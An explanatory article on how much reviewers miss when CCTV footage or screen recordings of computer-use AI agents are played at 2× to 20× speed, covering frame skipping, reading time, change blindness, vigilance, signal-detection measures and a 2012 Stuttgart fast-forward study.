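# How much reviewers miss when recorded footage is played faster than real time

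## What does it mean to review a recording faster than real time?

Reviewing a recording faster than real time means watching it at a higher speed than it was recorded. Police officers do this with security-camera footage and students with recorded lectures, and people who check the work of AI systems can do it with recordings of what those systems did on a computer screen. A 60-minute recording takes 30 minutes to watch at double speed, 15 minutes at four times speed and 7.5 minutes at eight times speed. Each doubling saves less time than the last. Going from normal to double speed saves 30 minutes, but going from four to eight times speed saves only 7.5. What the viewer misses depends on what they are trying to find out and on what the playback software does to the picture.

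Reviewers usually speed up footage because it is long. *Applying psychological science to the CCTV review process* (Hillstrom, Hope and Nee, 2008), a literature review for the British Home Office, assumed that police officers mostly spend hours reviewing closed-circuit television (CCTV) footage, and sometimes hundreds of hours when they have to lay out the timeline of a crime such as a terrorist attack. Makers of camera software treat fast playback as a standard control. Cisco Meraki's *Introduction to Rapid Review* lists speeds of 2×, 4×, 8× and 16×, and recommends them for investigations that involve several hours of footage and for daily security audits at the start or end of a shift. Cisco's product sheet, *Rapid Review* (2025), also gives a maximum of 16×, but a post on the company's blog gives 32×. IPConfigure's *playback speed control*, a manual page for the Orchid camera software,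 lists speeds up to 64×, and the manual for AxxonSoft's Intellect gives a maximum of 998×. Software for studying a piece of evidence closely can have a much lower maximum speed, such as 2× for the player in Axis' *Video player controls*.

These figures describe what the software can do, not how much a person can see at 16×. Neither Cisco's documentation nor its product sheet lists how many events a reviewer finds at each speed.

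### Speed, frames and time on screen

Playback speed is the number of seconds of recording that pass in one second of viewing, which is four at 4×. A video consists of still images, called frames, and its frame rate is the number of frames per second. The camera or computer sets the recording's frame rate when it stores the images. The display has its own frame rate, which is the number of images the reviewer's screen can show each second.

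A player can speed up footage by showing every recorded frame for a shorter time, as long as the display keeps up. Otherwise it has to leave some frames out, which is called frame skipping. To rewind at five times normal speed, for example, an older Microsoft server system sent the viewer a separate copy of the video that held only one in five of the original frames.

Which frames a player skips depends on how the video was compressed. Compression usually stores a complete picture (a key frame, or I-frame) only now and then, and stores just the changes in between. Decoding all those changes at high speed takes computing power, so many players show only the key frames. AxxonSoft's software does this from 12× when it plays one camera forwards, and from 4× when it plays several. According to *Why is the video playback choppy or jumpy*, Vivotek's Linux-based recorders do it at any speed above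 1×.

Cameras can be set to leave long gaps between key frames. The camera maker Hanwha Vision describes a support case in which the cameras recorded 30 frames per second but stored only one key frame in every 240, or one every eight seconds. The customer complained that playback skipped several seconds at a time, even at 2× speed. Anything that began and ended between two of those key frames never appeared on the reviewer's screen. Hanwha Vision recommended a key frame every 30 to 60 frames instead, or one every one to two seconds.

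Playback software may change more than the speed. Cisco's fast playback switches to a lower-resolution version of the footage and returns to full resolution at 1×, and AxxonSoft's player drops the recorded sound. Cisco Meraki's *Best Practices in Viewing MV Video*, a guide to the company's ordinary player, warns that the fastest keyboard shortcut, 4×, may not give a continuous picture. So the statement that somebody "reviewed the footage at 8×" gives the playback rate but not how many images the reviewer saw or how sharp they were.

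An event is anything in the recording that the reviewer is supposed to notice. It need not involve movement. One wrong digit in a payment form may be the only event in an hour of footage, and a crowd crossing a station may contain none. An event's time on screen is how long it is visible, which is its recorded duration divided by the playback speed. An error message that stayed open for four seconds is visible for two seconds at 2×, one second at 4× and half a second at 8×. Frame skipping can reduce that further, even to zero.

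### Finding, noticing and understanding

"Reviewing" covers at least three tasks, and there is no reason to assume that speed affects them equally.

The simplest task is finding a known target, such as a particular car or a man whose photograph lies next to the screen. The reviewer knows what to look for and can ignore the rest. In practice the description is often looser. Hillstrom and colleagues give the example of a suitcase, which could look quite different depending on its type or brand, and a suspect may be disguised. A Cisco blog post imagines a shop's security officer who has only a rough time and a green shirt to go on.

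A reviewer may also have to notice something that nobody specified beforehand, either because they have no description or because something equally important appears while they are looking for something else. Hillstrom and colleagues point out that people who review police footage, unlike those who watch live cameras, know that an event took place and so have some expectation of what to look for, though it may be inaccurate. They also warn that a reviewer absorbed in one search may overlook whatever falls outside it, and that this becomes more likely as the search gets harder. Someone checking a recording to see whether anything went wrong doesn't even know whether there is something to find.

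The remaining task is to understand who did what, in which order, and why. Hillstrom and colleagues compare it to reading a text, since the viewer has to keep earlier details in mind to make sense of later ones. They name several ways it can fail. The viewer may miss a crucial point that was visible only briefly, misjudge what matters and forget it, or see everything but not connect it with something from much earlier. Only the first is a failure to notice, so comprehension, meaning what the viewer can answer or recall about the content afterwards, can be poor even when detection is good. It can also be decent when detection is poor, if the parts the viewer did see are enough to reconstruct the rest.

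An experiment on one task is therefore weak evidence about another. A person scanning for a red car at 8× can reject most of the picture at a glance, whereas a person asked whether an hour of work was done properly has to judge all of it. Speed probably reduces accuracy more in the second task, but that needs to be measured separately.

### Hit rate, false alarm rate and d′

For the two spotting tasks, the obvious score is the hit rate, the share of events in the recording that the reviewer reports. If a recording contains ten events and the reviewer reports nine, the hit rate is 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of event-free moments or clips in which the reviewer reports an event.

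A hit rate means little without the false alarm rate. A reviewer who raises an alarm at every clip has a perfect hit rate without distinguishing clips that contain events from clips that don't. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain the problem with a simple model. Each clip gives the reviewer a weaker or stronger impression that it contains an event. Clips with events produce stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap because some real events look unremarkable and some harmless moments look suspicious. The reviewer says yes whenever the impression passes a threshold. Both rates therefore depend on the reviewer's sensitivity, which is how far apart the two groups of impressions lie, and on their response bias, which is where they set the threshold.

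The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") isolates the sensitivity. It is the distance between the averages of the two groups, counted in standard deviations, and the formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the area lies. With 90% hits and 10% false alarms, z is 1.282 for the hits and −1.282 for the false alarms, so d′ is about 2.56. If the hit rate falls to 70% and the false alarm rate stays at 10%, d′ falls to about 1.81. A d′ of zero means that the viewer cannot tell events from non-events at all.

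Now suppose that the same person reviews one set of clips at normal speed and a comparable set at 8×. The numbers are invented, and the two lower rows are different ways in which the fast review could turn out:

| Review | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |
| 8×, more misses | 70% | 10% | 1.81 |
| 8×, more false alarms | 90% | 30% | 1.81 |

In the last row, the hit rate has not fallen, but only because the reviewer says yes more often. The reviewer has become just as bad at telling events from non-events as in the row above. Two people can also have different hit rates and be equally good at telling events from non-events. In an exercise from WISE's online tutorial *Signal Detection*, one person has 90% hits and 30% false alarms and another has 68% hits and 9% false alarms, and both have a d′ of 1.81.

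The remedy for misses depends on whether reviewers fail to see events or hesitate to report them. Stanislaw and Todorov mention quality-control inspectors in factories, who often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. Usually the inspectors can still see faults as well as before but have become more reluctant to report them, and a remedy for reluctance would fail if their sensitivity had dropped. Similarly, if reviewers at 8× miss things because they hesitate to report a half-seen flicker, telling them to flag anything doubtful and look at it again at 1× will recover some of the events. Radiologists adopted a similar routine for X-rays, with a lenient first pass over all the images and a strict second look at the suspicious ones. No instruction will help if the event left no impression or never appeared on the screen.

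The formula for d′ assumes that the two groups of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that experimenters cannot test this with simple yes-or-no answers. A hit rate of 100% or a false alarm rate of zero makes d′ infinite, so experimenters conventionally replace these rates with ones slightly below 100% or slightly above zero.

Long recordings pose another problem because they aren't already divided into clips, and d′ depends on the clip length chosen. Suppose an hour of footage contains ten brief events, each in a different minute, and a reviewer reports nine of them and raises five false alarms, each in a different event-free minute. With one-minute clips, 50 clips are event-free, the false alarm rate is 10% and d′ is 2.56. With ten-second clips, 350 are event-free, the false alarm rate is 1.4% and d′ is about 3.47, although the reviewer's performance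 is the same. A comparison between speeds is fair only if the clips cover the same length of recorded time at each speed.

### What an AI agent's recording looks like

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for automated judges of these agents' work, mentions tasks that range from editing a spreadsheet to preparing a design across several desktop programs. At each step, the agent receives an image of the screen, chooses an action such as clicking or typing, and then receives a new image that shows the result. In the *SEAM* (2026) experiments, the agent had the current screenshot and the two before it at each step, plus a text log of everything it had done so far.

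One natural record of a run is therefore a slide show, with one screenshot per step and a log beside it. It may contain few images. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), where agents had to rebuild existing applications, three of the leading models received a median of 53 images per run, though these agents could also do much of their work in code. Software can also take screenshots at fixed intervals, regardless of what the agent is doing. *StreamEmbed* (2026), a paper on searching through stored screenshots, kept one image every five seconds for an agent working through 184 tasks, and it describes an emerging practice in which agents do the work and humans verify it later. Continuous video is the fullest record. For *OpenCUA* (2025), annotators recorded video of their screens along with mouse movements, clicks and key presses, and the project then reduced the video to key frames matched to actions.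 Those were human demonstrations, but the same tools could record an agent.

What "8×" means depends on the recording format. Continuous video has a playback speed in the ordinary sense. With one screenshot every five seconds, an hour yields 720 images, and at 8× each stays up for a little over 0.6 seconds. A dialog box that opened and closed between two screenshots is missing at every speed. Without time stamps, a slide show with one image per step has no playback speed, and the reviewer chooses how long to look at each image.

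In any of these formats, the content differs a lot from a street scene. There is usually no sound, since the agent does not talk while it works, and much of the picture is text. The picture often stays still for long stretches while the model computes its next action or a page loads. Consecutive screenshots are so similar that *ReVision* (2026) presents a method for removing the repetition before the images reach the model.

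The mistakes can be small and motionless. *VeriCUA* (2026), a system that checks agents' work automatically, gives the examples of a desktop design with text at the top instead of in the centre, and a web search for cheap shoes that ended on a keyword search page instead of the shop's category page, with prices above the user's limit. In both cases the checker had only the stored frames and logs, as a human reviewer of a recording would. In another example, an agent using a phone recommended a park, although a map on the screen 18 steps before the end had shown a closer one. Two of three automated judges passed the run. To catch that error, a reviewer has to read the map and remember both it and the user's request when the answer appears.

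## Why does faster playback make things harder to notice?

A reviewer watching at 8× can miss a map that stayed open for a few seconds. The player may have skipped the frames that showed it. The map may have appeared too briefly to read, or at the same moment as a bigger change elsewhere on the screen. Or the reviewer may have had too many other things to judge in that minute. These causes start to matter at different speeds and need different remedies. Faster playback can also mislead reviewers about things they did see, because it makes people look hurried.

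### Frames that never reach the screen

If a recording has 30 frames per second and the reviewer plays it at 8×, the player would have to show 240 frames per second. On a display that shows 30, it has to skip seven frames out of every eight. A display forces the player to skip frames only when

playback speed × recording frame rate > display frame rate.

A display that shows 60 frames per second can show every frame of a 30-frame-per-second recording at up to 2× speed. Above that, the player has to skip frames. If the recording has only two frames per second, even a 30-frame-per-second display can show all of it at up to 15×. Players that show only key frames start skipping at lower speeds and leave out much more.

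At 8× on a 30-frame display, the frames that the viewer gets to see lie 8 ÷ 30 = 0.27 seconds of recording apart. An event that lasted 0.1 seconds takes up three consecutive frames of a 30-frame recording. Since the player shows one frame in eight, the chance that it shows one of those three is 3/8, or 0.375. If the shown frames are evenly spaced and the event could start at any moment, the general formula is

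chance of appearing = recorded duration × display frame rate ÷ playback speed,

up to a maximum of 1. Anything that lasted at least 0.27 seconds will therefore appear at least once.

A faster display makes a brief event more likely to appear, but doesn't increase its average time on screen. At 60 frames per second, the player can show one frame in four, so the chance rises to 0.75, but the frame stays up for 17 milliseconds instead of 33. Multiplying the chance by the time the frame stays up gives 12.5 milliseconds on both displays, which is 0.1 seconds divided by eight. Frame skipping therefore doesn't reduce an event's average time on screen, but it means that some events stay up slightly longer than they would without skipping and others never appear.

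The same reasoning applies to key frames. Hanwha Vision's support case had one key frame every eight seconds, so an error message that stayed open for four seconds would have a 50% chance of appearing in one. If the player shows only key frames, slowing from 16× to 2× doesn't improve that chance. With a key frame every one or two seconds, as the company recommended, the message would always appear.

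At low frame rates, some brief events are lost during recording, before playback. A camera that stores two images per second misses a 0.1-second event four times out of five. If the camera does catch the event, a player running at 8× will still show the image, but for 62.5 milliseconds instead of half a second, so the viewer may miss it.

Skipping frames also leaves fewer frames of events that are long enough to appear. At 3× on a 30-frame display, the viewer gets ten frames for every recorded second. Hillstrom and colleagues describe an experiment in which deaf adults used a videophone at 10 or 15 frames per second. The difference affected how well they could lip-read but not how well they understood finger-spelling, because finger-spelling produces about four letters per second and ten frames are enough to catch each one. At 8× the same display shows only 3.75 frames per recorded second,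 less than one per letter, so some letters would vanish. The videophone ran at normal speed, so the experiment shows only the effect of having fewer frames. Hillstrom and colleagues conclude that a reduced frame rate will certainly hurt the detection of fast actions and brief targets, but may matter little when an action is slow or a target stays visible for more than a few frames.

### Less time on screen

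Even a player that shows every frame gives the viewer less time with each event, since time on screen shrinks in proportion to the playback speed:

| Recorded duration | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.25 s | 0.125 s | 0.0625 s |
| 2 s | 2 s | 1 s | 0.5 s | 0.25 s |
| 10 s | 10 s | 5 s | 2.5 s | 1.25 s |

The eyes typically rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second before jumping to the next, and they take about a fifth of a second to start moving towards something that has just appeared. An event that is visible for 0.25 seconds therefore gives the viewer roughly one look, and only if it happens close to where they are already looking. A half-second event played at 2× and a two-second event played at 8× are both visible for that long. A ten-second event at 8× is visible for 1.25 seconds, which leaves time for about five looks.

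People can recognise a picture faster than that in good conditions. In laboratory experiments with photographs shown at about eight a second, viewers can often pick out one that matches a description, such as "a boat", although they remember few of the others afterwards. This suggests that a search for a known target at 8× may be feasible when, as in those experiments, the whole picture is the target, it appears where the viewer is already looking, and the viewer knows what to look for. A small change in the corner of a busy screen has none of these advantages.

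The time people need also depends on picture quality. In an experiment by Hillstrom and colleagues, participants searched for icons on a computer desktop. Low contrast slowed them down and affected both the number and length of their looks, while blur made only a small difference. Reviewers are therefore likely to start missing a pale grey warning on a white page at a lower playback speed than a black one. The blur result is mildly reassuring about the use of lower resolution at high speed, although small print is harder to make out than icons.

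Reading is the slowest of these tasks. Adults read ordinary prose silently at about four words per second, so an error message of 12 words takes three seconds. If the message stayed open for four seconds, a viewer at normal speed can finish it with a second to spare. At 2× there is time for eight words, at 4× for four, and at 8× for two. The highest speed at which somebody could read all of a text is

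recorded duration × reading speed ÷ number of words,

which for this message is 4 × 4 ÷ 12, or about 1.3×. The same formula gives 8× for a page with 60 words that stayed open for two minutes. So text isn't always a problem at high speed, but short-lived text is. The real limit can lie on either side of the estimate. A reviewer who has seen the same message a hundred times recognises it from its shape or its first words, whereas one who has to find it on a crowded screen has used up some of the time before they start to read. Recorded speech has a separate limit, which depends on how fast listeners can follow it.

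### Broken motion and change blindness

Viewers learn a lot about what is happening from movement. Hillstrom and colleagues describe films of people moving in the dark with small lights attached to their bodies. Viewers could tell who somebody was and what they were doing while the lights moved, but not before. The pattern of movement matters too. People who had learned to recognise an unfamiliar object while it moved in a certain way were much slower to recognise it when the film ran backwards.

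Frame skipping damages this information. On a display showing 30 frames per second, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves about 5 centimetres between frames at normal speed and 37 centimetres at 8×, so the viewer sees a series of positions and has to infer the steps. Viewers of black-and-white CCTV footage were worse at spotting suspicious behaviour when researchers added a delay between frames that broke up the motion. But jerky video does not seem to change where people look. Viewers of television clips shown at 5 to 25 frames per second looked at much the same parts of the picture at each rate.

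Movement also draws attention to whatever has just changed. If a small window opens in an otherwise still picture, the flicker at that spot attracts the eye. When something hides the flicker, people can be very slow to find even a large change, which psychologists call change blindness. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark demonstrated this in *To See or Not to See* (1997) by alternating a photograph with an altered copy, with a brief blank screen between the two. Something in the scene appeared and disappeared, changed colour or moved, and the pictures kept alternating until the viewer responded or 60 seconds had passed. According to their 1996 conference abstract of the same name, each picture stayed up for 240 milliseconds and each blank for 80.

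Viewers found the changes extremely hard to identify, even though they were large and repeated. *Change Blindness*, a book chapter on this research, gives the example of a statue in front of a wall that is lower in the altered copy. Viewers needed more than 40 alternations on average to notice, which takes more than 11 seconds even with the shortest timings the chapter lists. They found the change much faster when Rensink and colleagues gave them a verbal hint, so poor visibility can't have been the problem. The viewers hadn't paid attention to the right thing, and the blank had removed the signal that would normally have led them to it.

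The effect doesn't require a blank screen. According to *To Have Seen or Not to Have Seen*, a look back at the experiment, large changes are hard to notice whenever they coincide with sudden motion elsewhere in the image. Other researchers have produced the effect by making the change during an eye movement, a blink or a cut in a film.

Fast playback plausibly causes change blindness too, although the flicker experiments didn't test this. When the player skips frames, everything that moves jumps, and each jump is a distraction. Faster playback also pushes separate changes together. Suppose a page finishes loading and one second later a number in a form on that page changes. At normal speed, the viewer has a second to get used to the new page, and the number then changes in a still picture. At 8×, the number changes an eighth of a second after the page, before the viewer has had time to look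 around. The change in the number is as large as before, but it stands out less because it comes so soon after the larger change.

A jump between key frames several seconds apart looks more like a cut in a film. Hillstrom and colleagues describe an experiment with film clips that contained deliberate continuity errors, such as a scarf that an actor wore in one shot but not the next. Viewers who didn't know about the errors seldom noticed any, and viewers asked to report every error found only about 22% of them. But everyone could pick out the films in which one actor replaced another when that was the task. This suggests that a reviewer at high speed will do much better with a specific question ("does the delivery address change?") than with a general instruction to look for anything odd.

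Reviewers can't easily tell how much they miss because of change blindness. Research cited by Hillstrom and colleagues found that people who have just learned about change blindness still underestimate how much it affects them. A reviewer's report that 4× feels comfortable is therefore weak evidence that 4× is safe.

Faster playback makes very slow changes easier to notice. The hour hand of a clock seems to stand still at normal speed but visibly turns in a time-lapse film. At 8×, a reviewer might notice that a car park has gradually emptied or that a progress bar has stopped advancing, while a viewer at normal speed would have to remember what the picture looked like minutes earlier. This benefit is mostly limited to slow developments, so a fast pass does not replace slower viewing for brief events.

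### More judgements per minute, fewer minutes

Faster playback gives the reviewer the same number of things to judge in less time. If an hour of footage contains 240 moments that deserve a look, the event rate rises from 4 per minute (one every 15 seconds) at normal speed to 32 per minute (about one every two seconds) at 8×. The review takes 7.5 minutes instead of 60.

Faster playback shortens the watch, which should help because people get worse at monitoring tasks as they go on (the vigilance decrement). In a 1948 study that Hillstrom and colleagues cite, well-trained and motivated radar operators were 10% less accurate after half an hour than at the start. *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance*, Donald's thesis on people who watch live security cameras, reports that performance usually falls during the first 20 to 35 minutes and then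 settles at a lower level. In some laboratory experiments it had fallen after only five minutes. If we take 20 minutes as the limit for a watch, a reviewer could finish 40 minutes of footage at 2×, 80 at 4× or 160 at 8×.

Hillstrom and colleagues note that vigilance is harder to sustain when information arrives quickly, its timing is unpredictable, it comes from several sources at once, or viewers have to compare targets with a memory instead of something in view. They say that reviewing CCTV footage involves all of these conditions except the first. Faster playback adds that one by raising the event rate.

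Faster playback seems to be particularly harmful when reviewers must also rely on memory. Researchers call a task simultaneous when the reviewer can compare two things directly, such as a face in the footage and a suspect's photograph next to the screen. In a successive task, the reviewer has to remember one of them, as when checking whether a total matches a figure from ten minutes earlier. Donald reports that the most severe losses of sensitivity over time occur in successive tasks with very rapid stimuli, and telling reviewers to flag anything doubtful won't make up for that loss. Keeping the task description visible beside the recording might help a little, since it turns part of the memory task into a direct comparison.

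It is also unclear how much a shorter watch protects against this loss. Donald lists watch length among the factors that do not appear to influence the decline in sensitivity, and infers that shorter shifts are unlikely to prevent it, though they may help performance in other ways. One family of theories attributes the decline to the continuous demand that monitoring places on mental resources, not to the passing of time. If so, a reviewer who makes 240 judgements in 7.5 minutes may end up as worn out as one who makes them in an hour, or more so, because there are no quiet moments in which to recover.

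Other theories predict the opposite. If attention drifts because the task is monotonous and gives the viewer too little to do, faster playback should keep people more alert. Donald finds mixed support for this prediction and several studies in favour of the resource theory. Each theory could be right for different recordings. For a night's footage of an empty corridor, boredom is probably the bigger danger, and 8× may well be better than 1×. For footage of a busy station, 8× gives the viewer more than they can process.

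The amount of activity also matters in experiments with several screens. Watching four cameras at once covers four hours of footage in one hour, as watching one camera at 4× does, but each event stays visible for its full duration. The British psychologists Tickner and Poulton, whose work Hillstrom and colleagues summarise, asked people to watch up to 16 screens showing scenes from in and around a prison. When the scenes contained almost no movement, viewers found 97% of moving targets on 16 screens. In a 1973 study with a lot of movement, where the targets were actions such as throwing an object, three groups of viewers found 59% to 63% on 16 screens. University participants found 76% with nine screens, 84% with four and 100% with one.

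*See no evil*, a review of surveillance research by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, describes a later experiment that separated the number of scenes from the amount of visual information in them. Detection was worse when there was more visual information, whether it came from one scene or several. Viewers also found relevant targets more often than less important ones, and the gap widened as the number of scenes grew. This suggests that overloaded viewers focus on what they believe matters most and neglect the rest. None of these experiments changed the playback speed, so they are only indirect evidence that faster footage overloads people.

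As of 2008, Hillstrom and colleagues knew of only one study that had tested whether people reviewing CCTV footage get worse at it over time, an effect called a vigilance decrement. Participants reviewed footage for four hours with a single ten-minute break in the middle, and their performance improved. Hillstrom and colleagues attribute this result to Tickner and Poulton's 1973 work, but the only four-hour video they describe in detail is from the pair's 1975 study. Viewers in that study watched footage of one street, looking for thefts, handovers of goods, and people whose photographs hung near the screen.

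Hillstrom and colleagues attach two caveats to the improvement. They found evidence that participants were still learning what their targets looked like, and this growing familiarity could have masked a decline in attention. The participants also had no experience of reviewing CCTV footage, so the result may not hold for professional reviewers. Professionals who already know the targets have less to learn, so they might show a decline that learning may have hidden in the novices.

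Even so, the study is a good reason not to apply laboratory results mechanically. Hillstrom and colleagues note that field studies generally find weaker decrements than laboratory studies, because people at work are more motivated, have more varied tasks and take short breaks. They also note that performance tends to improve with practice when viewers have to interpret what they see ("could this be a weapon?"), can compare it with its surroundings, and receive information slowly. They expect some such learning when police officers review footage for a single investigation. Faster playback delivers the information more quickly, so it may prevent that learning.

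Reviewers may miss more because their detection rate is low from the start than because it declines later. Donald criticises vigilance research for tending to assume that people detect enough at the beginning, since an operator with a steady but low hit rate also misses a lot. The same criticism applies to fast review. A reviewer at 8× may miss half of the brief events from the first minute onwards because they are on screen for too short a time, yet show no decline over 7.5 minutes.

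### People who look hurried

A reviewer can see an event clearly and still misjudge it because of the playback speed. Amped Software's *Playback Speed of a Video Can Affect the Interpretation of the Events* gives the example of an investigator watching footage of a car park after a burglary. An orange car races in one direction, turns round abruptly and drives back, and the driver's movements look rushed. At a different speed, the same driver seems to have taken a wrong turn and to be calmly going back. The company doesn't say which version, if either, is accurate. It adds that the wrong speed can make a walk look like a run or a caress look like a slap, so playback speed can be crucial when a court has to decide whether police officers used too much force. This is an illustration from a company that sells tools for analysing video evidence, not an experiment, and it doesn't show how often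 reviewers make such mistakes when they know they are watching at 4×.

There are reasons to expect an effect, though. Hillstrom and colleagues describe a study in which both novices and experienced camera operators could tell from real surveillance footage that people were about to become violent. Viewers evidently get information about intentions from the way people move, and playback speed changes how that movement looks.

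Camera operators also use pace as a clue. According to Hodgetts and colleagues, they may pay special attention to people who move too quickly, stand around, or seem to have no particular direction. At 8×, everybody on the screen moves quickly, so the reviewer may suspect people who were merely walking. Somebody who loitered outside a shop for two minutes is there for only 15 seconds, which looks like a short pause, so the reviewer may overlook them.

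Footage can play faster than real time even when the reviewer leaves the speed at 1×. Some cameras record more frames per second when something moves and fewer when nothing does. Amped Software warns that most standard players ignore the time stamps in such recordings and show all frames at an average rate. If a camera records 30 frames per second during movement and 5 during quiet periods, and the player shows 15 throughout, the movement runs at half speed and the quiet periods at three times normal speed. At the 4× setting, the movement runs at 2× and the quiet periods at 12×. If the camera printed a clock on the picture, the reviewer can check for this by comparing the clock with a watch at the 1× setting.

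## How well do people find things in fast-forwarded footage?

In their 2008 review for the Home Office, Hillstrom and colleagues found very little research on how well people review CCTV recordings. They relied heavily on studies of other jobs that involve searching and inspecting, and on laboratory experiments on the mental skills involved. They also recommended testing from time to time whether reviewers can find the evidence in footage made for the test.

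In a study published in 2012, computer scientists at the University of Stuttgart asked people to search sped-up surveillance footage, but showed each scene at only one speed. Earlier, information scientists in the United States had tested video previews, which are very fast versions of a video that help people decide whether to watch it. They compared several speeds, but used documentaries and films. Drawing a curve of how misses rise with speed would require playing the same recording at 1×, 2×, 4× and 8×, which neither group did.

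### The Stuttgart study

The most detailed account is Kurzhals's diploma thesis, *Fast-Forward Video Visualization* (2012). The article that followed, *Evaluation of Fast-Forward Video Visualization* (Hoferlin, Kurzhals and colleagues, 2012), draws its conclusions from a study of the same size and design. Most of the study's limits arise because the group wanted to find the best way to display fast-forwarded video, not to measure how much viewers miss at higher speeds.

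Twenty-four people aged 20 to 31, most of them students, searched two recordings from fixed cameras. One lasted 15 minutes and 16 seconds and showed a quiet car park with a road and a footpath. The other lasted 17 minutes and 49 seconds and showed a wide view of a street with heavy traffic. Kurzhals played the car park at 20× and the street at 10×, because the street had more movement and a larger area to watch.

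He had inserted a cartoon figure into both recordings, based on the character in the *Where's Wally?* picture books. He gave it less conspicuous clothes, removed its outlines and animated its steps so that it could walk along the same paths as the real people. It appeared 13 times in the car park and eight times in the street. Participants could not pause the clips, and they pressed a buzzer whenever they saw the figure. A press counted as correct if the figure was on the screen or had disappeared no more than two seconds earlier, and a symbol immediately showed whether the press was right or wrong.

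Each participant watched each scene four times, once with each display method. To keep people from learning when the figure would appear, Kurzhals made four versions of each recording with the appearances at different times. He also used all 24 possible orders of the four methods, one for each participant.

The speed of the car park clip is uncertain. Kurzhals writes that the sped-up clip lasted 57 seconds, but at 20× it would last only about 46. A 57-second clip fits 16×, the speed he used in a pilot study, so the number is probably left over from the pilot. He also told participants that the clip ran at 20×, so that is the more likely speed for the main study. The length he gives for the street clip, 1 minute and 46 seconds, does fit 10×.

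#### Four ways of drawing fast video

The recordings and the sped-up clips both had 25 frames per second, so at 20× each image in a clip represented 20 recorded frames, or 0.8 seconds of recording. The four methods differed in how they used those 20 frames to produce the image.

- **Frame skipping** showed one of them and dropped the other 19, as most ordinary players do.
- **Blending** merged successive frames, so moving objects became blurred, as in a photograph with a long exposure.
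- **Object trails** kept a sharp picture of each moving object and added ghost images of it at its earlier positions, with a bright streak behind it.
- **Predictive trajectories** added an arrow that pointed to where each object would go next, and a bright tail that showed where it had been.

Object trails need a fixed camera, because the software has to separate moving objects from a still background. Predictive trajectories also need software that recognises and follows every object. Kurzhals chose recordings that already had this tracking information, so his participants didn't have to cope with all the errors that automatic tracking would make on new footage. Such errors could matter a great deal, because a review cited by Hillstrom and colleagues suggests that people do worse with an automated aid than without one if the aid is right less than 70% of the time.

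#### How the researchers scored the viewers

Kurzhals combined misses and false presses into one number, the F1 score. It has two ingredients. Recall is the share of figures that the participant found, which is the same as the hit rate. Precision is the share of the participant's presses that were correct. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

and the score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that a participant finds 10 of the 13 figures in the car park and presses wrongly twice. Recall is 10/13, precision is 10/12 and F1 is 0.80. Another participant who finds 12 figures and presses wrongly five times also has an F1 of 0.80, although they missed one figure and the first participant missed three.

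These two results are not equally good for someone reviewing evidence, because a false press leads to a second look, whereas a miss may never be discovered. Kurzhals makes the same point and says that misses should count for more in practice. He still gave precision and recall equal weight, because participants both overlooked the figure and mistook other people or objects for it. F1 also leaves out the event-free moments when participants correctly did nothing, so it can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate or d′.

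#### Plain frame skipping held up best

In the quiet scene at 20×, participants scored significantly higher with frame skipping and object trails than with blending and predictive trajectories. Kurzhals found no significant difference between frame skipping and object trails. In the busy scene at 10×, scores for the four methods were closer together, and only the difference between frame skipping and blending was significant.

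At 20×, people who saw blending first found only a fraction of the figures. Those who saw it last did better, partly because they had learned where the figure could appear and guessed. Kurzhals therefore thinks that blending is worse for recognition than its scores suggest, and useful only up to roughly 10×. The arrows and tails distracted some participants so much that they didn't look at the object in between, and in crowded places the tails covered other people.

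Kurzhals had expected frame skipping to do well at recognition, since most people are used to searching video that way, but he had hoped that the ghost images would do slightly better. A small difference is easy to miss with 24 participants, and he says that the two methods need a closer comparison. His statistical tests also treated the four sets of scores as if they came from different people, which usually makes it harder to detect a difference between methods that the same people used.

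Kurzhals also showed participants the methods in pairs and asked which one made movement easier to follow. A method got one point for each win and half a point for each tie, up to a maximum of 144. Predictive trajectories got 91, frame skipping 86.5, object trails 59 and blending 51.5. But participants hardly agreed with each other. Kendall's coefficient of agreement, which is 1 when everybody makes the same choices, was only 0.07. The scores also reflect participants' opinions, not whether they followed the movement correctly.

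Hoferlin and colleagues conclude that object trails support recognition and predictive trajectories are most useful for seeing motion, but that frame skipping is surprisingly reasonable for both. The study gives someone searching fast footage no reason to replace an ordinary player's frame skipping with any of the alternatives, but a fairly strong reason to turn off software that blends frames to make high-speed playback look smoother.

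#### Nearly 100% at 16×

Before the main study, Kurzhals tried the task on four people, with the quiet scene at 16×. They scored around 100% with every display method, which made it impossible to tell the methods apart. He therefore raised the speed to 20× and added figures in harder places, such as inside a group of people or briefly along the edge of the picture.

The pilot mainly shows that reviewers can still see long events at very high speeds. It doesn't show that they can watch all quiet footage at 16× without missing anything. A person who takes 20 seconds to walk across a car park is on screen for 1.25 seconds at 16×, long enough for about five looks. A two-second theft from a car would be visible for an eighth of a second. The participants also knew exactly what the target looked like. The pilot is therefore good evidence that a reviewer can look for a known person in a nearly empty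 scene at 16×, but weak evidence for almost any other kind of review.

### Why the Stuttgart scores don't show what speed costs

The participants saw the figure at normal speed only in the instructions. Nobody searched a whole recording at 1×, so there is no baseline for separating the effect of speed from the difficulty of the hiding places. Someone watching at 20× who missed a figure walking through a group of people might have missed it at normal speed too.

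The car park always ran at 20× and the street always at 10×, so a difference between their scores could come from the speed, the traffic, the camera's field of view or the hiding places. Between the pilot and the main study, Kurzhals both made the clip faster and added harder figures, so if scores fell, we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the extra speed.

The scoring rule made the quiet scene easier than it looks. Each of the 13 figures had a two-second grace period in which a press counted as correct. If those periods didn't overlap, they filled 26 of the clip's 46 seconds, not counting the time the figures were visible, so random presses would have been right about half of the time. In the street clip, the grace periods for eight figures add up to only 16 of 107 seconds, so random presses would have succeeded much less often.

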